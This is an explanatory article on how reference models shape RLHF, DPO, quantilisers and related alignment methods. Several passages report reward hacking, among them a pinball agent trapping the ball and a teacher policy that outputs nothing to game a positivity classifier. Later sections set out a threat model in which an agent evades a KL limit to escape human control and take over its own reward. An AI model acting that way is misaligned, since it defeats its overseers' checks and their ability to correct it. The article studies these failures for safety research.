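# How the choice of reference model shapes alignment methods

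## What is a reference model, and where do alignment methods use one?

A reference model is a language model that another model is compared against. Many methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use one. They compare the probability a model gives to a response, the reward the response earns, or the activity inside the network with the same quantity from the reference model, so the outcome depends on both models.

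The reference is supposed to represent, for example, sensible language or the state of the network before its latest round of training. The subtraction yields a number even when the reference doesn't represent what it should, so an unsuitable reference tends to bias the result without any visible failure.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

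π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, meaning the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, each token is an action. Multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number (100 tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹), so programs add their logarithms instead. All logarithms here are natural.

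### From pretraining to preferences

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage leaves behind a model that could serve as a reference for the next.

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The model's probabilities reflect how often people write something, which is a poor guide to whether they should write it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

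Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on demonstrations, which are example responses of the desired kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The team hired about 40 contractors and built a set of about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. This stage produces the SFT model.

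Then come preferences. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, so labelers rank several responses to the same prompt. In the InstructGPT work they ranked between four and nine at a time, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any response a single score, r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

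probability that labelers prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and the pairs don't determine where zero should lie. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

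In the last stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The log-ratio and KL divergence

The basic comparison between a policy and its reference is the log-ratio:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The log-ratio is positive when the response is likelier under the policy, negative when it is likelier under the reference, and zero when both assign it the same probability. The policy gives the answer above a probability of 0.30. If the reference gives it 0.10, the log-ratio is log 3, or +1.10. Changing only the reference, to one that gives the answer 0.60, makes the log-ratio log ½, or −0.69.

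How the log-ratio affects training depends on the method. RLHF usually multiplies it by a weight β and subtracts the product from the reward. With β at 0.1, this answer loses 0.11 points under the first reference and gains 0.07 under the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the same product as a score of the answer's quality, called the implicit reward, which is positive under the first reference and negative under the second. In both methods, changing the reference can flip the log-ratio's sign and reverse its effect.

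KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself produces:

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y

Suppose the prompt allows only one other answer, so the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. Its divergence is 0.15 from the first reference (0.10 and 0.90) and 0.18 from the second (0.60 and 0.40). These values are similar even though the policy has moved in opposite directions from the two references. A KL figure on its own measures how far the policy is from the reference, not whether the change was an improvement.

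The order of the two models matters. Swapping the policy and the first reference in the formula changes 0.15 to 0.12, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that putting the policy first makes the penalty large where the policy puts substantial probability on something the reference makes unlikely. If the reference gave our answer a probability of 0.0001, the log-ratio would be 8.0. Responses that the reference favours barely affect the average if the policy hardly ever produces them.

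There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the program samples responses from the policy, looks up the probability of each token under both models, and averages the differences. The reference therefore has to run alongside the policy throughout training.

### What the reference is taken to represent

Contrastive decoding compares trained models during text generation, whereas RLHF and DPO compare models to train one of them. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtract a small model's log-probability for each candidate token from a large model's, and favour tokens with a big difference. They use the small model, which they call the amateur, because it exaggerates faults of the large one, the expert, such as repetition and drifting off topic. Li and colleagues point out that small models also get plenty right, so an unrestricted subtraction would also penalise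 sound grammar and common sense.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the on-policy version as one in which the teacher's signal applies to text the student has written. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) builds a reward from the log-ratio between the teacher and a reference model. When the teacher was stronger than the student, the method worked better if the reference was the teacher before its reinforcement learning rather than the student's initial policy.

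The goal of model diffing is to find out what fine-tuning did to a model by comparing it with its base model. *Diff Mining* (2026), for instance, compares the two models' logits, the raw token scores that a model turns into probabilities. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes the difficulty of establishing that a feature of the fine-tuned model comes from the fine-tuning. Another survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns that training the comparison tool can create some of the apparent differences.

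| Use | Which model usually serves as reference | What users assume it represents | What goes wrong if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in RLHF | The SFT model | Fluent, varied text on which the reward model is reliable | The penalty holds the policy near the reference's faults and charges it for leaving them |
| DPO | The SFT model from which the policy starts | The source of the preference pairs | The implicit reward credits or blames responses for a mismatch between reference and data |
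| Reward baseline | The starting model, through its samples; human-written answers can take its place | Ordinary performance | Zero sits too low or too high, and mediocre responses pass for good or bad ones |
| Contrastive decoding | The smallest model of the same family | The larger model's faults, in stronger form | The subtraction penalises correct basics and can favour implausible tokens |
| Distillation | The student's initial policy, or the teacher before reinforcement learning | The teacher without the skill it is meant to pass on | The log-ratio also rewards differences that have nothing to do with the skill |
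| Model diffing | The base model | The network before the fine-tuning under study | Researchers attribute differences to the fine-tuning that arose elsewhere |

### How a copy of the starting model became the default

The KL penalty is older than large language models. Control theorists had already studied KL control, in which an agent maximises a reward but is penalised for departing from some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a small network on melodies from a collection of 30,000 songs, then tuned it by reinforcement learning on hand-written rules of music theory, such as staying in key. The researchers knew the rules captured only part of what makes a melody pleasant, so they kept a frozen copy of the trained network and also rewarded the new one for choosing notes that were likely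 under the copy.

Tuning reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies. A comparison network that learned from the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give.

A second experiment in the same paper is an early example of a reference model passing its biases on to the tuned model. The network had to generate drug-like molecules as strings of characters. Tuning raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the tuned network tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to the rewards, which simple strings satisfied easily, and partly to the original network,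 which already gave carbon a high probability.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) next used a reference model in dialogue. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, they trained chat systems on a fixed set of past conversations. A system that cannot try out new replies while it learns tends to overrate the ones it has no data about. They penalized the systems for departing from a pretrained model, which kept the replies realistic. They also proposed an early alternative to using a copy of a single model as the reference, which was to use a weighted average of many dialogue models. The weights could depend on each model's quality or its share of the stored data.

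Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and to rewards learned from human choices. The policy began as a copy of the language model ρ, and ρ also served as the reference:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × [log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)]

Ziegler and colleagues also used ρ to scale the reward, which they adjusted to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from ρ. They used the penalty to preserve variety in the output and to keep the policy from moving to text on which the reward model was no longer valid. In the story-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid and the penalty had to keep it coherent and relevant. Without the penalty, in a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward,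 the policy produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". For these tasks, ρ was a pretrained model that they had first fine-tuned on books.

An accident in that project shows how little the penalty guarantees. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the worst-rated text while still keeping it to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, so the policy soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text.

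A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the SFT model as the reference instead when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, applying the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model over 100 times its size, and the recipe became standard. Lambert's textbook still describes a KL penalty towards a reference as the most popular form of restraint in RLHF as of 2026, though Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists recent recipes for tool-using agents that leave it out.

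Developers use the starting model as the reference partly for convenience. They already have it, and it shares the policy's vocabulary, so the two can be compared token by token. The two are identical at the first step and every log-ratio is zero, so whatever the penalty measures later comes from training. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers considered using the previous reinforcement-learning policy as both the new starting point and the new reference. They went back to the most recent supervised model each time because reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of the output too much, to the point where one model favoured summaries that opened with a subject followed by the word "reflects".

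The most principled reason to use the SFT model as the reference is that, if labelers compared its responses, the reward model learned from text of that kind, and its scores are meaningful for a policy that stays close. Rafailov and colleagues apply similar reasoning to DPO. They use the SFT model that generated the preference pairs when it is available. Otherwise, they train a stand-in on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the unknown source of the data. By the time of *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the typical DPO reference was the SFT model about to be trained, which may or may not have generated the pairs. Even if it did, this is only a reason to think the reference resembles the data, not that it is safe or accurate.

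## How does the reference shape the result of KL-regularised RLHF?

With a perfect optimiser and a network that could represent any distribution, RLHF would converge to a policy that balances the reward against the KL penalty and can be written as an exact formula. The reference model's probabilities are a factor in that formula, so its biases stay in the final policy however long training runs.

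### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt x, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y) − β × KL(π || π_ref)

Writing out the KL divergence brings everything under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x)]

Any reward r equals β × log exp(r/β), so all three terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y|x) × log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

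The expression under π(y|x) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Their total is Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and dividing by it gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π || π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence between π and π* is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same result.

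The last line also lets us describe RLHF as fitting the policy to a target distribution, which the reward, the reference and β determine before training starts.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum π* as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, meaning the probabilities held before some evidence arrives. It multiplies each one by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to get the posterior. In this reading, the reference is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. RLHF then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting another distribution to minimise the KL divergence between them.

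On this reading, the KL penalty is there to keep the best policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that, without the penalty, it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

They also distinguish defining the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. An unsuitable reference defines the wrong target, so a better optimiser only brings the policy closer to it. Methods that skip training have the same problem. For example, sampling from the reference and discarding every response that contains a curse word produces a model that never curses, but the remaining responses keep the reference's relative probabilities.

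The Bayesian analogy doesn't show that the SFT model is a good prior. A prior is useful when it holds information that the evidence lacks. The SFT model has such information about grammar, since the reward model may score gibberish almost at random. On matters of taste, however, developers want the labelers' preferences, and the SFT model's probabilities mostly reflect what was common in its training text. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on practical settings.

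### Comparing two responses

Dividing the optimal probability of one response by that of another cancels Z(x):

log [π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = log [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw most of their conclusions from this equation. If two responses get the same reward, the last term is zero and their odds at the optimum are the same as under the reference. For example, if two correct proofs get the same reward and one is 15 times likelier under the reference, it is still 15 times likelier at the optimum. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this ratio, because β no longer appears in the equation.

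A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect, because a policy that starts as a copy of the reference will almost never produce the response, so its reward will almost never affect training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) finds this limit in a related method whose target is also a frozen reference reweighted by exponentiated reward. That method can keep or reweight the kinds of output already in the reference but cannot add new ones.

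When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower reference probability. A response that is 1,000 times less likely than another under the reference needs a reward advantage of 6.9 × β to become equally likely under the optimised policy, which is 6.9 points at β = 1 and 0.69 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference made the lower-scoring option about 6.7 times likelier. According to the equation, the two options should be equally likely at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the higher-scoring option became the likelier one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

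### A 70/30 preference

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer B by 70 to 30. A perfect Bradley-Terry reward model scores B higher by log(70/30), or 0.85. The reference gives B a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

With β = 1, the odds for B at the optimum are 1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27, so the policy gives B about 21%, even though most people prefer it. With β = 0.1, the reward gap is multiplied by ten, so the odds are 1/9 × (7/3)¹⁰, or about 532 to 1, and B gets 99.8%. With β = 1 and a reference that gives both answers equal probability, B gets exactly 70%.

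| β | B's share if the reference gives it 10% | If the reference gives it 50% | If the reference gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 52% | 91% |
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.28 | 70% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Only the reference changes along each row. At β = 1, changing it moves B's share from 21% to 95%, although people's preferences stay the same. At β = 0.1, the reference hardly matters, and the minority answer disappears even with a uniform reference, so the reward gap and the small β cause the disappearance.

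A β of 0.28 restores the 70% when the reference gives B 10%, but overshoots in the other two columns. Developers normally use one β for all prompts, but the reference's odds vary between prompts, so tuning β cannot remove the bias in general.

### A bias that a perfect reward model leaves in place

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy preference matching if its probabilities are proportional to exp(r(x, y)). In the example, such a policy gives B a probability of 70%. Xiao, Li and colleagues prove that the standard KL penalty doesn't produce a preference matching policy, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. So better preference data can't fix this, and stopping training early only leaves the policy partway to a biased target.

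Changing the divergence doesn't remove the reference's influence either. Xiao and colleagues repeat the analysis for f-divergences, a broad family of measures that includes KL, and the reference's odds still multiply the result. KL is the best of the family, because with an even reference and β = 1, the policy misses the human split under all the others. GX-Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two models in the penalty and found that the optimum has a different shape, but responses with equal rewards still keep the reference's odds.

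When the reference gives almost all the probability to one answer, so does the policy, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. To see how common such lopsided references are, they sampled two responses per prompt and computed each one's share of the pair's combined probability. Under the reference versions of the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect this is partly due to length, because each extra token lowers a response's probability.

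That measurement only covers exact strings, though. An opinion can be worded in thousands of ways, and the probability the policy gives it is the sum over all of them. A large gap in probability between two responses therefore doesn't show that the policy has lost either opinion.

### Replacing the reference with an entropy term

To find a penalty that does match preferences, Xiao and colleagues asked what function of the policy's own probability would make exp(r) the optimum. The condition takes the form of a differential equation, and its solution, apart from terms that don't affect training, is −log π(y|x). The new objective is therefore the average of

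r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

The average of −log π(y|x) is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is. The objective therefore rewards variety directly, with a weight of one. Removing the reference in this way is equivalent to using KL-regularised RLHF with β = 1 and a uniform reference, which gives every possible string the same probability.

A uniform reference does little to keep a model's output in natural English. OPT-1.3B chooses from 50,272 tokens at every step, and nearly all combinations of them are meaningless. When Xiao and colleagues trained it with the entropy term alone, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so high values usually indicate unnatural text. Llama-2-7B did better, but one of its outputs consisted largely of the word "thank".

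They therefore reintroduced the reference as a filter. The entropy term applies where the reference's probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty applies below it. The reference still determines what counts as language, but it no longer determines how the policy should divide its probability among acceptable responses.

They tested this on a public dataset of human preferences about assistant replies. They measured preference matching divergence, which is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses, so zero is a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the divergence was 2.23 under standard RLHF and 1.57 under their method. On OPT-1.3B with β = 0.1, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

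These are real improvements, but the values are still far from zero, and the method had side effects. In the Llama comparison, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues attribute this drop to the filter. At β = 0.1 the gain on Llama was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Both models are small and old by current standards.

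### Should a policy match the spread of human preferences?

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. Whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80 matters to the decision, and the chain can't learn the size of the split from a model that always names the favourite. The case for matching the proportions of people's preferences is strongest when a model stands in for a population, as in a simulated survey.

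The case for matching is much weaker for questions with a right answer, where a matching policy would repeat common errors. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. However, a reward model doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of question. Korbak and colleagues cite labeler agreement rates of 68% in the work of Stiennon and colleagues and 72% for InstructGPT. The disagreement could come from carelessness or vague instructions as well as real differences in taste. They also note that labelers, often recruited from one or two parts of the world, may not represent the general population.

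Even on matters of opinion, a person who asks once gets only one sample. If three in ten people are recommended A and the other seven B, none would learn that opinion is divided. An answer that describes the split would often serve them better.

Another technical problem is that matching at the level of strings gives more probability to opinions that have more wordings. If opinion B could be phrased in three times as many ways as opinion A, and every phrasing had the same reward, the matching policy would choose B 75% of the time.

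These points don't fix the standard objective. At β = 1 in the example, the policy gives B 21%, which is wrong whether the goal is to match the 70/30 split or to follow the majority.

### When the target itself lacks diversity

Models often produce less varied output after reinforcement learning. On mathematics and programming tasks, they tend to solve a larger share of problems in one attempt (pass@1), but for large k, the share they solve at least once in k attempts (pass@k) can fall below that of the starting model (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*).

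GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the KL-regularised objective itself often specifies a loss of diversity. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the optimal policy makes the better response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times likelier than the other. The reference doesn't contribute to this difference, which depends only on the rewards and β.

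Even when the reference covers every solution, the optimum can concentrate on one strategy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that once the reward gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly, including in runs with a KL penalty.

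But the optimum isn't always narrower than human opinion. If the reference gave B 30% in the earlier example, the policy at β = 1 would choose A and B equally often, which is more varied than people's 70/30. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains more generally that whether the optimum is narrower depends on the reward, the reference and the human distribution. It also separates concentration that the objective causes from errors in fitting the policy, which more data may reduce.

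### Rewards of zero or one

In many reasoning tasks, a program checks the answer and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. All correct answers earn the same reward, so any difference in their probabilities under the optimal policy comes from the reference.

Dymetman analyses what happens as the KL penalty weight β shrinks to zero. With no penalty, every policy that is always correct is equally good, including one that always repeats a single answer. With a very small penalty, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to correct answers, which preserves their relative probabilities. In a toy case with five answers, the reference gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the limit gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

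Because real networks can't represent every distribution, a small β can do harm. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the same toy case. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions among correct answers, while the other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Below a β of roughly 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because its extra five points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty.

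In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) likewise blame the way reinforcement learning approaches its target, because a policy that minimises KL(π || π*) can miss whole regions of the target with little penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a flexible enough network would reach the target anyway. So they disagree about how closely large language models can fit these targets in practice.

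An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the optimum that training targets is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, the likelier answer under the reference, which fits the idea that the reference's bias persists. But when rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference's odds, so it doesn't explain why runs collapsed to one number or why any settled on 2.

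Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism that could fill the gap. Under idealised training without a penalty, the log-odds between two outcomes change at the rate

p₁ × a₁ − p₂ × a₂

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Take two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and let wrong answers have the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The first gets a push of 0.16 and the second 0.08, purely because the first is already more common.

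As wrong answers become rare, the advantages shrink and the push weakens, while a KL penalty pulls the odds back toward the reference's. With a small β that pull is slight, so after a run of ordinary length the policy can end up narrower than its target. Sinha and colleagues also trained policies on a grid with four equally rewarded peaks. The standard algorithm concentrated on one peak despite an entropy bonus, which acts much like a KL penalty with a uniform reference. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the current batch, the policy covered all four peaks.

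### Changing the target

A drop in entropy alone doesn't show that any of this has happened. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model that stops giving wrong answers loses entropy even if its correct answers keep the same odds relative to each other. The paper proposes applying the KL penalty only to correct responses, to preserve their variety without penalising the policy for abandoning errors. On mathematics problems, this worked better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

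GX-Chen and colleagues cancel the reference's influence among good responses instead. They pick the response z that is likeliest under the reference among those scoring above a threshold, and replace the reward of every other good response y with

r(x, z) + β × [log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Substituting this into the equation for two responses makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. For responses below the threshold, the reference keeps its usual role. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce both about equally often. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-1.7B trained this way gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.01 before training and 3.96 with a standard algorithm. Reversing the order of the models in the KL penalty raised the average to 4.62, and only this improvement over the baselines was larger than the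 margin of error. In both versions, a separate measure of diversity in meaning was lower than before training.

Some recipes replace the reference during training with a recent copy of the policy. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the KL penalty but uses a guide function to reshape the distribution that the penalty pulls the policy toward. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@k on difficult mathematics benchmarks.

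## Is a policy safe if it stays close to its reference?

Developers use the KL penalty for safety as well as for fluency and variety. They reason that a careful person would almost never do something disastrous, so a policy that stays close to that person's behaviour would almost never do so either. This argument holds only if the reference behaves like the careful person, even in situations that nobody has demonstrated, and if the measure of closeness limits rare disasters as well as common faults.

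### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this reasoning precise by proposing an agent called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The agent starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it approaches always choosing the best action the person might take.

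Restricting the choice to the top tenth of a distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times likelier. In general:

quantiliser's probability of an action ≤ reference's probability of it / q

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of.

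The KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantiliser. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 keeps the log-ratio of every action at or below log 10, or about 2.3, while a KL limit of 2.3 applies only to the average log-ratio. If the reference takes an action one time in a million, a policy under that KL limit could take it about 20% of the time, while the quantiliser would take it at most once in 100,000 choices.

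Taylor's guarantee also has limits. Ten times the reference's harm may still be too much, and the factor multiplies over repeated choices. Three separate choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

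Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Carey treats true performance as the sum of an explicit reward and an implicit part that nobody wrote down. If the demonstrations lose at most k points on the implicit part on average, and the explicit reward never underestimates performance, a quantiliser's average true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. If the explicit reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

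Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated environments. Agents that maximised the explicit reward exploited it every time. In video pinball, for example, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers so it bounced indefinitely. Quantilisers had better true performance than these agents in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only environment where the guarantee applied. In these tests, staying close to the demonstrations gave most of the protection, and selecting the high-reward ones added little.

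### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In RLHF, the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, which doesn't behave exactly as they do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make the penalty for moving away from the reference ineffective.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is very accurate by the usual measure, with KL(person || imitator) at 0.005. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy || person) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes the action that the person never takes. Small values of KL(person || imitator) and KL(policy || imitator) therefore put no limit on KL(policy || person).

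Training an imitator reduces KL(person || imitator). With the models in this order, the divergence barely changes if the imitator gives a little probability to an action the person never takes. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability wherever the action leads to reward.

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows how little this can cost. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The argument runs as follows:

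1. Choose an event that has never happened in the data and that a short program can recognise.
2. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts whatever actions earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. Both programs have made identical predictions so far, so the data can't favour either. The variant has a lower weight only because it is longer. If it needs n extra bits, its weight is at least 2⁻ⁿ times the original's.
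4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least about 2⁻ⁿ of its probability to reward-maximising behaviour.
5. A policy that adopts this behaviour pays at most about n × log 2 in KL divergence, however long it continues.

The extra code has to recognise the event, compute the utility, set a target utility and search for a policy that reaches it. If this code took 20 bits, the variants would hold about a millionth of the weight, and the switch would add at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence. A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

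This bound doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behave, so it offers no extra protection against behavior they would never have shown. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that could get the highest reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward. Such an agent could behave normally until something simple and new happened, then switch to this strategy without exceeding its KL limit.

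More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, with the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen growing more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Replacing KL with another measure of distance may make things worse. Cohen and colleagues analyse total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two policies' probabilities. Under a limit on that distance, only actions that maximise the reward gain probability, even if the reference perfectly copies the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything the reference gives zero probability.

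### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference for the policy that wrote the teacher's lines. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

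When the policy found a profitable strategy, the reward outweighed the usual penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. The team therefore designed a policy network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, earning 0.5 each time. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, the policy couldn't ensure empty replies, but it used nearly all of its budget moving towards them and partly succeeded.

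Most of the KL came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contains several empty replies, the reference also predicts another, so staying silent adds almost no KL. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher's share of empty replies went up, although its average KL per token went down. The 10-nat teacher's share stayed about the same. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL, since behaviour can change completely while the average per token stays low. For example, 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 per token.

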